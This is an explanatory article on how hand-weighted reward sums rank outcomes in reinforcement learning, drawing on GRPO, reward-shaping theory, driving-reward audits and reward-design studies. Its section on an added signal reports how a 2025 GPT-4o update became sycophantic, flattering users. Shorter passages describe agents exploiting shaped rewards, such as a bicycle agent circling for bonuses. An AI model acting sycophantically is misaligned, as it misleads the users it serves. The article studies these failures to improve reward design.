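# Hand-weighted rewards in reinforcement learning: how several quality signals become one score, and when the resulting preferences are inconsistent

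## Rewards, rankings and what consistency means

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers train game players, robot controllers and language models this way. The algorithm works by increasing a single number, but the people who build the system usually want several things. For example, they may want a robot to reach its target, move smoothly and avoid wearing out its motors. They commonly measure each aspect separately, multiply each measurement by a weight chosen by hand, and add the results.

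Such a sum settles every conflict between the aspects, including conflicts the designer never thought about. If a fixed rule gives every outcome one real number, it cannot prefer one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, whatever the weights. Its scores can still change abruptly, stay constant across different outcomes, or rank outcomes wrongly. Circular preferences and reversals can arise when a system compares answers in pairs, scores each answer relative to the others in its batch, or changes the weights during training.

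A coding assistant will serve as the example throughout. It is a language model that receives a request and writes a program. Three signals measure each answer from 0 to 1: the share of tests the program passes, its clarity as a second model grades it, and its brevity. These three values together form the answer's reward profile. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the scalar reward is

r = 0.6 × tests + 0.2 × clarity + 0.2 × brevity.

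### From a score to a change in behaviour

The assistant's policy is the neural network that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An episode is one complete run, which here is one answer. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Later rewards are usually multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward three steps away counts γ³ times as much as an immediate one. A walking robot may get a reward at every step, but the coding assistant gets only one, at the end of its answer, so its return is that reward.

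A policy-gradient algorithm samples answers from the current policy and, for each token, computes the change in the network's parameters that would make that token more probable. It multiplies this change by a coefficient before applying it, so a positive coefficient makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), describes several training methods in this form. When a model imitates selected answers, the coefficient is always 1; in reinforcement learning, it depends on the reward. Because the algorithm uses the reward only as a multiplier and doesn't need its slope, the policy can still learn from a reward that changes in sudden steps.

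The raw reward would make a poor coefficient. If every reward were positive, every sampled answer would get a push upwards, good or bad. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how far an answer scored above or below some baseline. The older method PPO trains a second network, typically of similar size to the policy, to predict that baseline. GRPO drops this network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments) and takes the group's own average as the baseline:

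advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. For a group of four invented answers the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Answer | Tests | Clarity | Brevity | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.70 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.45 |
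| D | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | −1.34 |

Within the group the advantages keep the order of the rewards. Across groups they need not. Put answer B beside three answers that each earn 0.80, and its advantage falls from +0.45 to −1.73, although its own reward is still 0.70. The same thing happens with plain pass-or-fail rewards, the case that *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) works through: if a fraction q of the group is correct, a correct answer gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), which is 1.73 when one answer in four is correct and 0.58 when three are. If all the rewards are equal the standard deviation is zero, and implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by it. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the quality of the estimate also depends on the size of the group, the diversity of its rewards and the convention for computing the standard deviation. (The table divides the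 squared deviations by four; dividing by three would shrink every advantage a little.)

### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

People who build such sums often say that they are shaping the reward, a phrase with a strict and a loose meaning. In the strict sense, a reward R already defines the goal, and the designer adds a term F only to help the learner reach it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe shaping as the use of additional training rewards to guide the agent. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the agent trains on R + F but is evaluated on R alone, so F has failed if it changes which policy is best. Bahrpeyma's example is a 1998 bicycle simulation in which the rider learned to circle and collect the bonus for progress without ever reaching the goal.

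Ng and colleagues identified a form of F that is always safe. Each state s has a number Φ(s), its potential, and moving from s to s′ adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted terms cancel in pairs, leaving γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). If final states have zero potential, only −Φ(first state) remains, and no action can change that. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this condition for episodes of finite length. The added rewards change when the learner gets its reward but not how the policies rank. Ng and colleagues also proved conversely that, apart from rescaling R, any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

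In the loose sense, shaping means designing the whole reward from several terms. The generated rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) may include components such as penalties for stagnation. Because these rewards do not have the potential-based form, the paper explicitly disclaims any guarantee that they preserve the best policy. Even a milestone bonus given only once can change which policy is best.

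The coding assistant could fall under either meaning. If its builders want only working programs, and reward clarity because they expect clear drafts to lead to working ones, they are shaping in the strict sense. They are doing it badly, because a clarity bonus on the finished answer does not cancel. If they want clarity for its own sake, there is no separate R to check against, and the weights are the only written statement of the goal. Most hand-weighted sums are of this second kind, so theorems about preserving an existing goal give their designers little help.

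### Rankings, and why a fixed score cannot cycle

The basic relation in a ranking is "at least as good as", from which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) derives the others. X is strictly better than Y if X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X. The two are equal in value if each is at least as good as the other. A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if X over Y and Y over Z always imply X over Z. A preference cycle is a circle of strict preferences, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

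A cycle leaves no best option to choose, and it may also be exploitable. The encyclopedia retells the standard story of a stamp collector with cyclic tastes who pays ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. After three swaps she holds the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer. (The argument assumes that some sum of money is always worth paying for the next swap, which is open to dispute.)

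No such circle can come from a fixed scoring function. The proof takes three lines.

1. Let f give each outcome a real number, and rank X above Y exactly when f(X) > f(Y).
2. Suppose that X ranks above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Then f(X) > f(Y) > f(Z) > f(X).
3. So f(X) > f(X), which is false of every number; hence there is no such circle.

The same argument applies to circles of any length and to any f, including one that adds, multiplies, caps, rounds or imposes a pass mark. But f must stay the same from one comparison to the next, and f(X) must depend only on X. Changing the weights halfway through training breaks the first requirement. GRPO's advantage, read as a score for an answer, breaks the second, as answer B showed. A rule that only compares answers two at a time may not correspond to any f.

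The proof also applies to a trained reward model, which is a network that has learned from human judgements to score answers. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) offers machine-checked proofs that, under stated conditions, the ranking from a learned reward is complete and transitive. But if the human judgements are circular, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the model will still rank the answers in order, and that ranking must contradict at least one of the judgements. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on learning from human feedback, describes reward modelling as at best a compression of many dimensions into a single scalar. He adds that human preferences drift over time and vary with how the choices are displayed.

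Completeness also rules out leaving two outcomes unranked. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask what common scale could be used to compare a walk on the beach with eating breakfast. Someone may reasonably have no view on which is better, which differs from finding them equally good. A scalar reward cannot express that difference, because any two outcomes either get different scores or tie.

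### Three things people call discontinuity

The simplest discontinuity is a jump in the reward when a signal changes slightly. If the assistant's reward includes a bonus of 0.5 for passing at least 90% of the tests, a program that passes 90% earns half a point more than a nearly identical one that passes 89%.

A policy switch is a jump in the best policy, and it can happen without a step in the reward. For example, as the weight on brevity rises smoothly, long and thorough answers may stay best up to some value, and short ones become best just beyond it.

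The third usage comes from expected-utility theory, the branch of decision theory that deals with choices under uncertainty. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states the continuity axiom in its usual form. If X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then there is some probability p for which a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise is exactly as good as getting Y for certain.

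Maximising the expected value of a bounded reward satisfies this axiom even when the reward has a step in it. Let x ≥ y ≥ z be the expected rewards of the three options. The gamble's expected reward, px + (1 − p)z, changes linearly from z to x as p goes from 0 to 1 and equals y at p = (y − z)/(x − z), or at every p if all three are equal. Boundedness matters only because it keeps these expected values finite. With the original weights, answer B (0.70) breaks even with a gamble between A (0.80) and D (0.50) at p = 2/3. The bonus for passing 90% of the tests raises A to 1.30 and lowers the break-even point to p = 1/4, so it is worth taking more risk to get A.

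The axiom does fail if the cut-off applies to an average instead of to each answer. Suppose the builders require the average share of tests passed to be at least 0.9 and, subject to that, want the greatest average clarity. Policy X averages exactly 0.9 on tests and is very clear, Y averages 1.0 and is less clear, and Z averages 0.5. X beats Y, and Y beats Z. But mixing any chance of Z into X, however small, lowers the average below 0.9 and puts the mixture behind Y, so no mixture of X and Z ranks equal to Y. Bowling and colleagues use a similar construction to show that hard constraints on expected reward can violate both continuity and independence (explained below).

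A real-valued score always produces a transitive ranking, but some transitive rankings cannot be represented by such a score. One example is a lexicographic ranking that gives tests absolute priority over clarity, so that no gain in clarity can make up for any loss in tests. This ranking is complete and transitive, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*.

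### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Bowling and colleagues set out to define the phrase and find the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

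In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) define a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point in time onwards, the distribution of histories it produces is always at least as good as the other's. The two policies may trade places for a long time before that point. A reward captures the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does.

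On this reading, the hypothesis holds for rewards that depend only on the latest step exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Three are completeness, transitivity and continuity. A fourth, independence, requires that if X is at least as good as Y, mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both preserves that order. These four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that preferences satisfy them exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces those preferences. Independence excludes many attitudes to risk, such as a wish to penalise the variance of results as well as raise their average.

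Bowling and colleagues call the fifth axiom temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same first step before two different futures may shrink the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, but may not reverse the preference. The utility of a step t followed by a history h is then r(t) + γ(t)u(h). A house style can violate the axiom. Suppose the assistant edits two files and should use tabs in both or spaces in both. In the second file, tabs must get a higher reward than spaces if the first file used tabs, and a lower reward if it used spaces. A reward that depends only on the current file can't meet both requirements. Letting the reward depend on the first file as well solves the problem, and a reward for a finished answer can depend on the whole text anyway.

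Adding a constant to the utility of every complete outcome, or multiplying all utilities by a positive number, changes no preference. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward given at each step is unique only up to a positive multiplier. Adding a constant to this reward can change preferences, because a small bonus at every step would favor longer episodes.

Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Their theorem implies that a suitable scalar reward exists if the preferences over the taxi's histories obey the axioms. This scalar need not be a weighted sum of the three signals the designer happened to measure, and the theorem does not provide weights for a designer who has not already worked out those preferences.

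## How designers choose the weights and test the result

No theorem determines the weights, so designers usually start with a guess, train a policy, watch what it does and adjust the weights. The resulting rewards can contain trade-offs that nobody would accept if they were stated explicitly.

### Some published rewards

In one standard benchmark task, a simulated two-legged walker has to run. Its reward combines three signals between 0 and 1: "stand" for the height of the torso, "upright" for its angle and "move" for forward speed. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke) quotes the formula in the first row of the table below. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the full rewards from ten driving papers, compiled after asking most of the papers' authors for missing details. The table includes three of these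 rewards.

The last row comes from *ICPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a method for training language models to reason. "Answer" scores the final answer, and "format" scores its layout. The third term is meant to raise the reward for good answers that have a low probability under the current model. It is capped, and its weight rises and then falls during training.

| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
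| Simulated walker, running | ((3 × stand + upright) / 4) × ((5 × move + 1) / 6) |
| Driving in the CARLA simulator | metres of progress + 0.05 × gain in speed (km/h) − 0.00002 × collision damage − 2 × increase in overlap with the sidewalk − 2 × increase in overlap with the other lane |
| Crossing an intersection | −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision, +1 for arriving |
| Driving through a crowd | −0.1 per step, −0.1 for each step with acceleration, −1000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v |
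| Reasoning by a language model | 0.9 × answer + 0.1 × format + a varying confidence term |

A rubric is another form of weighted sum. The designer writes a checklist and gives each item points, which serve as the weights. A second model then marks each item as met or not met, so each signal is either 1 or 0. Suppose a rubric for the coding assistant gives 5 points for handling empty input, 3 for explaining the method and 2 for using the names the user asked for. An answer that does everything except explain the method gets 7 out of 10.

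### A weight as an exchange rate

Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. The coding assistant's reward weights tests at 0.6 and brevity at 0.2, a ratio of 3, so a program that passes ten percentage points more of the tests can score 0.3 lower on brevity and still earn the same reward. This trade-off is the same whether a program passes almost none of the tests or nearly all of them.

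In the CARLA reward, each metre of progress earns 1 point. Collision damage is scored from 0 to 1 and weighted by 0.00002, so wrecking the car subtracts only as much as 0.02 millimetres of progress would earn. Moving entirely into the opposite lane lowers the reward by the equivalent of two metres. A collision also ends the episode, so a car that crashes loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. This lost reward makes up nearly all of the penalty for crashing.

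The walker's reward is a product, so the effect of changing one signal depends on other signals. Raising "stand" by 0.1 adds 0.075 to the reward at full speed but only 0.0125 when the walker isn't moving. Yu and colleagues found that a policy trained on this reward kept the torso upright but failed to hold the required height, although "stand" has three times the weight of "upright". The formula allows this, since an upright walker at full speed with "stand" at 0.8 earns 0.85, while one at full height with "move" at 0.8 earns 0.83. The weight affects how much extra height adds to the reward, but the walker's body and physics determine how much speed it loses by gaining that height. A policy can therefore neglect a signal with a high weight if improving it would reduce other signals too much.

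### Why the nominal weight can mislead

A weight also depends on the units of its signal. If CARLA's damage signal ran from 0 to 100,000, the same weight of 0.00002 would make a wrecked car subtract as much reward as two metres of progress add. Length penalties for language models can instead be larger than their weights suggest. At 0.001 per token, a thousand extra tokens would subtract 1 from the score, more than the 0.9 that a correct answer adds.

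Even when all signals run from 0 to 1, they may not vary equally. Take the four answers A to D from the table in the previous section. Clarity and brevity both have weight 0.2. But the standard deviation of clarity across the four answers is 0.07 and that of brevity is 0.20, so after weighting they move the reward by about 0.014 and 0.040. Brevity has nearly three times the influence of clarity at the same nominal weight. Tests, with a standard deviation of 0.27 and a weight of 0.6, move it by 0.16. A signal that never varies has no influence at all: once every answer has the right format, 0.1 × format adds the same amount to each of them, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's average. (Some methods divide each signal by its spread before adding, which causes problems of its own.)

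When two signals measure the same thing, it gets extra weight even if the designer didn't intend it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Both terms count damage to the car, so the total weight on that damage is higher than the weight in either term alone.

They also suggest a more principled way to choose exchange rates, by expressing every outcome in money so that the terms need no weights. Some prices already exist, though others, such as the price of frightening a passenger, are harder to find. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to value small reductions in the risk of death.

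### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied 10 closely. They developed eight checks for flaws in a reward. Most need no training run, but the search for loopholes starts from the behaviour of trained policies. Failing any of the first four checks shows a fault in the reward, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

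| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | 13 of 19 clearly rewarded heuristics such as staying near the lane's centre; of the 8 among these that they studied closely, none discussed any guarantee that this was safe |
| Ranking that contradicts human consensus | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 tolerate more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
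| Loopholes that a policy can learn | no catastrophic case; one racing car hugged the centre of the track |
| Missing outcomes | no count |
| Outcomes counted twice | no count |
| Design by trial and error | all 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The second check compares two trajectories, a trajectory being the full course of one episode. In one, the car drives well and crashes halfway to its destination. In the other it stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that anyone with a stake in the matter would rather leave the car parked. On a one-kilometre route the CARLA reward gives the crash 500 for distance and 3 for gaining speed, then subtracts 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for the damage. The total is 501, against 0 for the parked car. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven ranked the crash higher. (In the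 tenth paper's task, collisions appear to be impossible.)

The two rewards that passed went on to a test of risk. This uses the gamble from the continuity axiom: find the probability p of a successful drive at which setting out, with a crash as the only alternative, is worth exactly as much as staying parked. For the intersection reward, Knox and colleagues estimated a return of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying parked until time runs out, and 0.8 for success. The calculation is

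p = (−1 − (−10.1)) / (0.8 − (−10.1)) = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835.

Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as the car completes slightly more than five crossings per crash. At 20 metres per crossing, that is one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

The crowd-driving reward, the strictest of the nine, breaks even at p = 0.962, or one collision per 1.02 kilometres. (The paper's appendix lists a crash return of −515.71, which omits the speed term, but the published p matches the full formula's value of about −2,342.) Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a policy at this break-even point would crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

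These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. One of the seven rewards that failed the ordering test is for a racing video game, where real-world safety isn't the standard. But no plausible change of assumptions would eliminate a gap like 501 to 0.

A designer could justify a mild collision penalty because the car crashes constantly early in training, and a severe penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they recommend starting from a better policy, or using a low collision weight at first and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the designer has to specify the true value.

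### Trial and error, observed

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people, who each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. The participants came from four US research universities. Most were PhD students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research.

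In this game, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The goal is for the agent to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. The obvious choice, 1 when fed and 0 when hungry, encodes the goal exactly, and every algorithm available to participants could learn from it, but 97% of them still shaped the reward.

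In a study by Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants' final rewards had a best policy that did as well as the best policy for the true task when food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best (1.0), followed by being only hungry (0.3), being only thirsty (−0.35), and being both hungry and thirsty (−1.0). This is a sensible ranking of single moments, but the algorithm maximises a sum over many moments, so the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on most steps. The study found that 83% of participants judged states one at a time like this, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

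The other problem was overfitting, meaning that a reward works with one learning set-up and fails with others. Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. They retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward that the participant had tried and dropped beat the final choice by a wide margin on at least one algorithm. This is a generous definition of overfitting, since a participant who tried four rewards had three discarded ones, and any of them could win on any of the three algorithms. The result shows that the final choices were fragile, but not that each participant had tuned the reward to a particular algorithm.

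A larger computational experiment by Booth and colleagues supports the broader claim. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same game and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the true task. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Changing the discount factor gave values between 0.04 and 0.12. This also changes how returns are calculated, so learning alone may not explain that result. Changing the learning rate, which doesn't affect how returns are calculated, gave 0.11. Across four algorithms and a smaller set of 107 rewards, the values ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

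All of these results come from one small game with a known measure of success, which most real projects lack. Still, they suggest that an agent learning well with a set of weights is only weak evidence for those weights, since the same weights may fail with a different algorithm.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

A designer can avoid this dependence on the algorithm by testing the reward's ranking directly. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the designer computes the return of each trajectory, and the coefficient measures how often the two orders agree. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

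(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

Here P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A potential-based shaping term doesn't affect the result if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state.

Their worked example is again about driving. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a risky trip that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, for an expected return of 4. The reward therefore ranks the risky trip above staying parked, while a person would probably rank them the other way. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The coefficient counts all disagreements equally, even though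 this one is about whether a car that crashes on one trip in ten should be on the road.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps designers in a study with 11 practitioners, also using Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw pairs of rewards with a ranking of 12 trajectories, and had to choose the reward in each pair that better matched the ranking. They picked the reward that led to better policies 65% of the time with the formulas alone, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a chart. Their mental workload ratings fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale.

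The practical gain is probably smaller than that. The ranking came from the game's own measure of success rather than from a person, and the comparison of working times didn't count the effort of producing the ranking. Participants also chose between finished rewards instead of setting weights. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants tuned the weights themselves for a simulated lunar lander. For that study, one of the researchers judged 148 pairs of video clips. When both clips in a pair showed a failure, the researcher preferred a quick crash to a long hover before an inevitable crash, because the quick crash saved fuel. Comparisons like this can determine the relative weights of fuel and time in the air even when neither clip shows desirable behaviour.

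### Finding weights by asking questions

Designers can also use the same comparisons to choose the weights. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start with every possible set of weights and use the answer to each comparison to rule out the sets that contradict it.

One cut can be worked by hand. Let the coding assistant's weights on tests, clarity and brevity be t, c and b. Answer A has the reward profile (1.0, 0.6, 0.4) and answer C has (0.5, 0.7, 0.8), so A minus C is (0.5, −0.1, −0.4). If a person prefers A, the weights must satisfy

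0.5t − 0.1c − 0.4b ≥ 0.

The weights for which the left side is exactly 0 form a plane through the origin, and the person's answer rules out all the weights on one side of it. For example, if c is 0.2 and the three weights add up to 1, then b = 0.8 − t, and the condition becomes 0.9t ≥ 0.34, or t ≥ 0.378.

The designer next asks about an invented answer E with the profile (0.8, 0.6, 0.8), which passes fewer tests than A but is much shorter. If the person prefers E to A, then 0.4b ≥ 0.2t, so t ≤ 0.533. The two questions narrow t to between 0.378 and 0.533. This rules out the original weight of 0.6, under which A scores 0.80 and E scores 0.76.

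Shi and Knox invent the pairs so that each question splits the remaining region of possible weights through a central point. With n signals, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the desired precision. For three signals, a starting size of 1 and a precision of 0.01, this formula gives about 25 using base-2 logarithms, but it omits a constant factor. Shi and Knox present only theory and haven't tested the method on people. An invented pair may describe outcomes that no real policy could produce, and people may judge such pairs badly.

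### When no weights fit

The method assumes that the designer has measured everything that matters, that the trade-offs between signals are constant, and that the person answers consistently. Shi and Knox defend the linear form partly because it is easy to interpret, and they point out that a designer can build nonlinear effects into the signals themselves. But sometimes no set of weights can reproduce a person's answers.

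Designers can check whether any weights fit a set of comparisons by subtracting the rejected profile from the preferred one in each comparison. If some of these differences can be multiplied by positive numbers so that they add up to zero, no weights fit. Suitable weights would give every difference a positive score, so the sum would also have a positive score, but a profile of zeros always scores zero. For strict preferences, a standard theorem says that if no such sum equals zero, suitable weights exist, provided weights may be negative.

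Circular answers always fail the test, because (X − Y) + (Y − Z) + (Z − X) = 0. Consistent answers can fail it too. Someone who wants programs to score well on both tests and clarity might prefer (0.8, 0.8) to both (1.0, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.0). The differences are (−0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2), which add up to zero. Knox and colleagues mention a driving goal with the same difficulty. A trip counts as a success only if the car arrives and doesn't collide with anything, which no constant penalty per collision can express.

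Shi and Knox's procedure never produces contradictory constraints, as they promise, but this doesn't protect against either problem. Every new question splits the remaining region, so some weights remain whichever answer the person gives. If the person above says that (0.8, 0.8) beats (1.0, 0.6), the procedure concludes that clarity weighs at least as much as tests. All the remaining weights then rank (0.6, 1.0) at least as high as (0.8, 0.8), so the procedure doesn't ask about that pair, even though the person would have ranked it the other way. A slip of attention can also lead to the wrong weights without causing a contradiction. A designer can catch such errors by leaving some comparisons out of the fitting and checking the final weights against them with the alignment coefficient.

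### Tests in place of weights

Yu and colleagues replace the weights with a list of tests. For the running walker, the cosine of the torso's angle must be at least 0.9, its height must exceed 1.2 and its speed must reach 8. Each quantity has a pass-or-fail test that defines success and a numerical measurement that guides learning. To compare two trajectories, the algorithm counts the tests each one passes. If the counts are equal, it compares the results of individual tests, from most to least often failed by past trajectories, and then the numerical measurements. A neural network learns a return from these comparisons, and the policy still trains on a single number, a reward derived from that return.

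On the walker, this method matched the speed of the policy trained on the standard reward and also met the height requirement, which that policy had missed, but its behaviour was less steady. On the four simulated tasks that Yu and colleagues plot, it did about as well as the hand-built rewards or better when they paired it with the learning algorithm they had designed it for. With PPO the results were mixed, and on some tasks it fell well behind. The designer still makes choices by hand, but chooses pass marks instead of weights. "The torso must stay above 1.2" is easier to discuss with a colleague than "height has weight 3". However, the method treats any two trajectories that pass every test as equal, even if one is much better.

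### An added signal that weakened the others

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

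OpenAI didn't publish its weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen without anyone lowering the weight on the main signal. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The honest answer leads by 0.1 on the main signal alone, but adding the ratings with any weight above 0.2 puts the flattering answer ahead. At a weight of 0.25, for example, the honest answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.925.

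Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the positive results.

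## What a weighted sum can rank, and why the best policy can switch suddenly

A weighted sum replaces several numbers with one, so different reward profiles can have the same total, an effect called aliasing. The three answers below all earn 0.70 under the coding assistant's original weights.

| Answer | Tests | Clarity | Brevity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| F | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
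| G | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Answer G fails half its tests, but under these weights its perfect clarity and brevity exactly make up for this. If the three answers appeared in one GRPO group, they would get the same advantage, so training would reinforce them equally. The total also doesn't show why it changed. *SAW* (2026) points out that fixed weights do not distinguish leftover noise in a signal that has stopped improving from a real gain in another signal.

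One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every signal and higher on at least one. A dominating profile always gets the higher total as long as every weight is positive. If a weight is zero, the two can tie. In an example from *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), one action earns 0.8 and 0.2 on two signals and another earns 0.8 and 0.7. The second action dominates the first, but they tie when all the weight is on the first signal.

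With positive weights, two different profiles can have the same total only if each is better than the other on some signal. Such a tie is consistent and creates no cycle, but the reward doesn't determine which of the two outcomes to choose. Sudden switches in behaviour start from ties like this.

### A policy that no weight selects

Training ranks whole policies by their average reward. Because the weighted sum is linear, weighting each answer's signals and then averaging the totals gives the same result as averaging the signals first and then weighting them. A policy's score therefore depends only on its average signals, so each policy can be treated as a point with those averages as its coordinates.

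Suppose the coding assistant has only two signals, accuracy and brevity, and three available policies. The careful policy averages 0.90 on accuracy and 0.30 on brevity, the terse policy 0.80 and 0.60, and the middle policy 0.84 and 0.44. With weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on brevity, their scores are:

- careful: 0.90w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.30 + 0.60w
- terse: 0.80w + 0.60(1 − w) = 0.60 + 0.20w
- middle: 0.84w + 0.44(1 − w) = 0.44 + 0.40w

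| w | Careful | Terse | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.72 | **0.74** | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | **0.75** | **0.75** | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | **0.78** | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The terse policy is best when w is below 0.75, and the careful one is best above that. The middle policy beats the careful one only when w is below 0.70, and it beats the terse one only when w is above 0.80. No weight meets both conditions, so the middle policy is never best.

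This happens because the second step, from middle to terse, gains more brevity per unit of accuracy lost than the first, from careful to middle. The first step loses 0.06 in accuracy and gains 0.14 in brevity, or about 2.3 units of brevity per unit of accuracy. The second loses 0.04 in accuracy and gains 0.16 in brevity, or 4 units of brevity per unit of accuracy. Any weights for which the first step raises the score will therefore also make the second step raise it.

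On a graph with accuracy on the horizontal axis and brevity on the vertical axis, all points with the same total lie on a straight line. Raising the total moves this line outwards, and the best policy is the last one it touches. Changing w only tilts the line. The middle policy lies 0.04 below the segment that joins the other two, so it is never the last policy the line touches, whatever the value of w.

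The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other available policy dominates, and all three policies here are on it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the convex hull as the smaller set of policies that are best for some choice of weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar case with three mining sites, where the third yields too little to be on the hull. It also plots each policy's score against w as a straight line. The best achievable score at each w is the highest line there, so it has a kink but no jump where two of these lines cross.

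In the example, the best score is 0.75 on both sides of the switch, but the best policy's accuracy jumps by 0.10 and its brevity by 0.30. These jumps occur even though the reward contains no clamp, threshold or gate, and every score changes smoothly with w.

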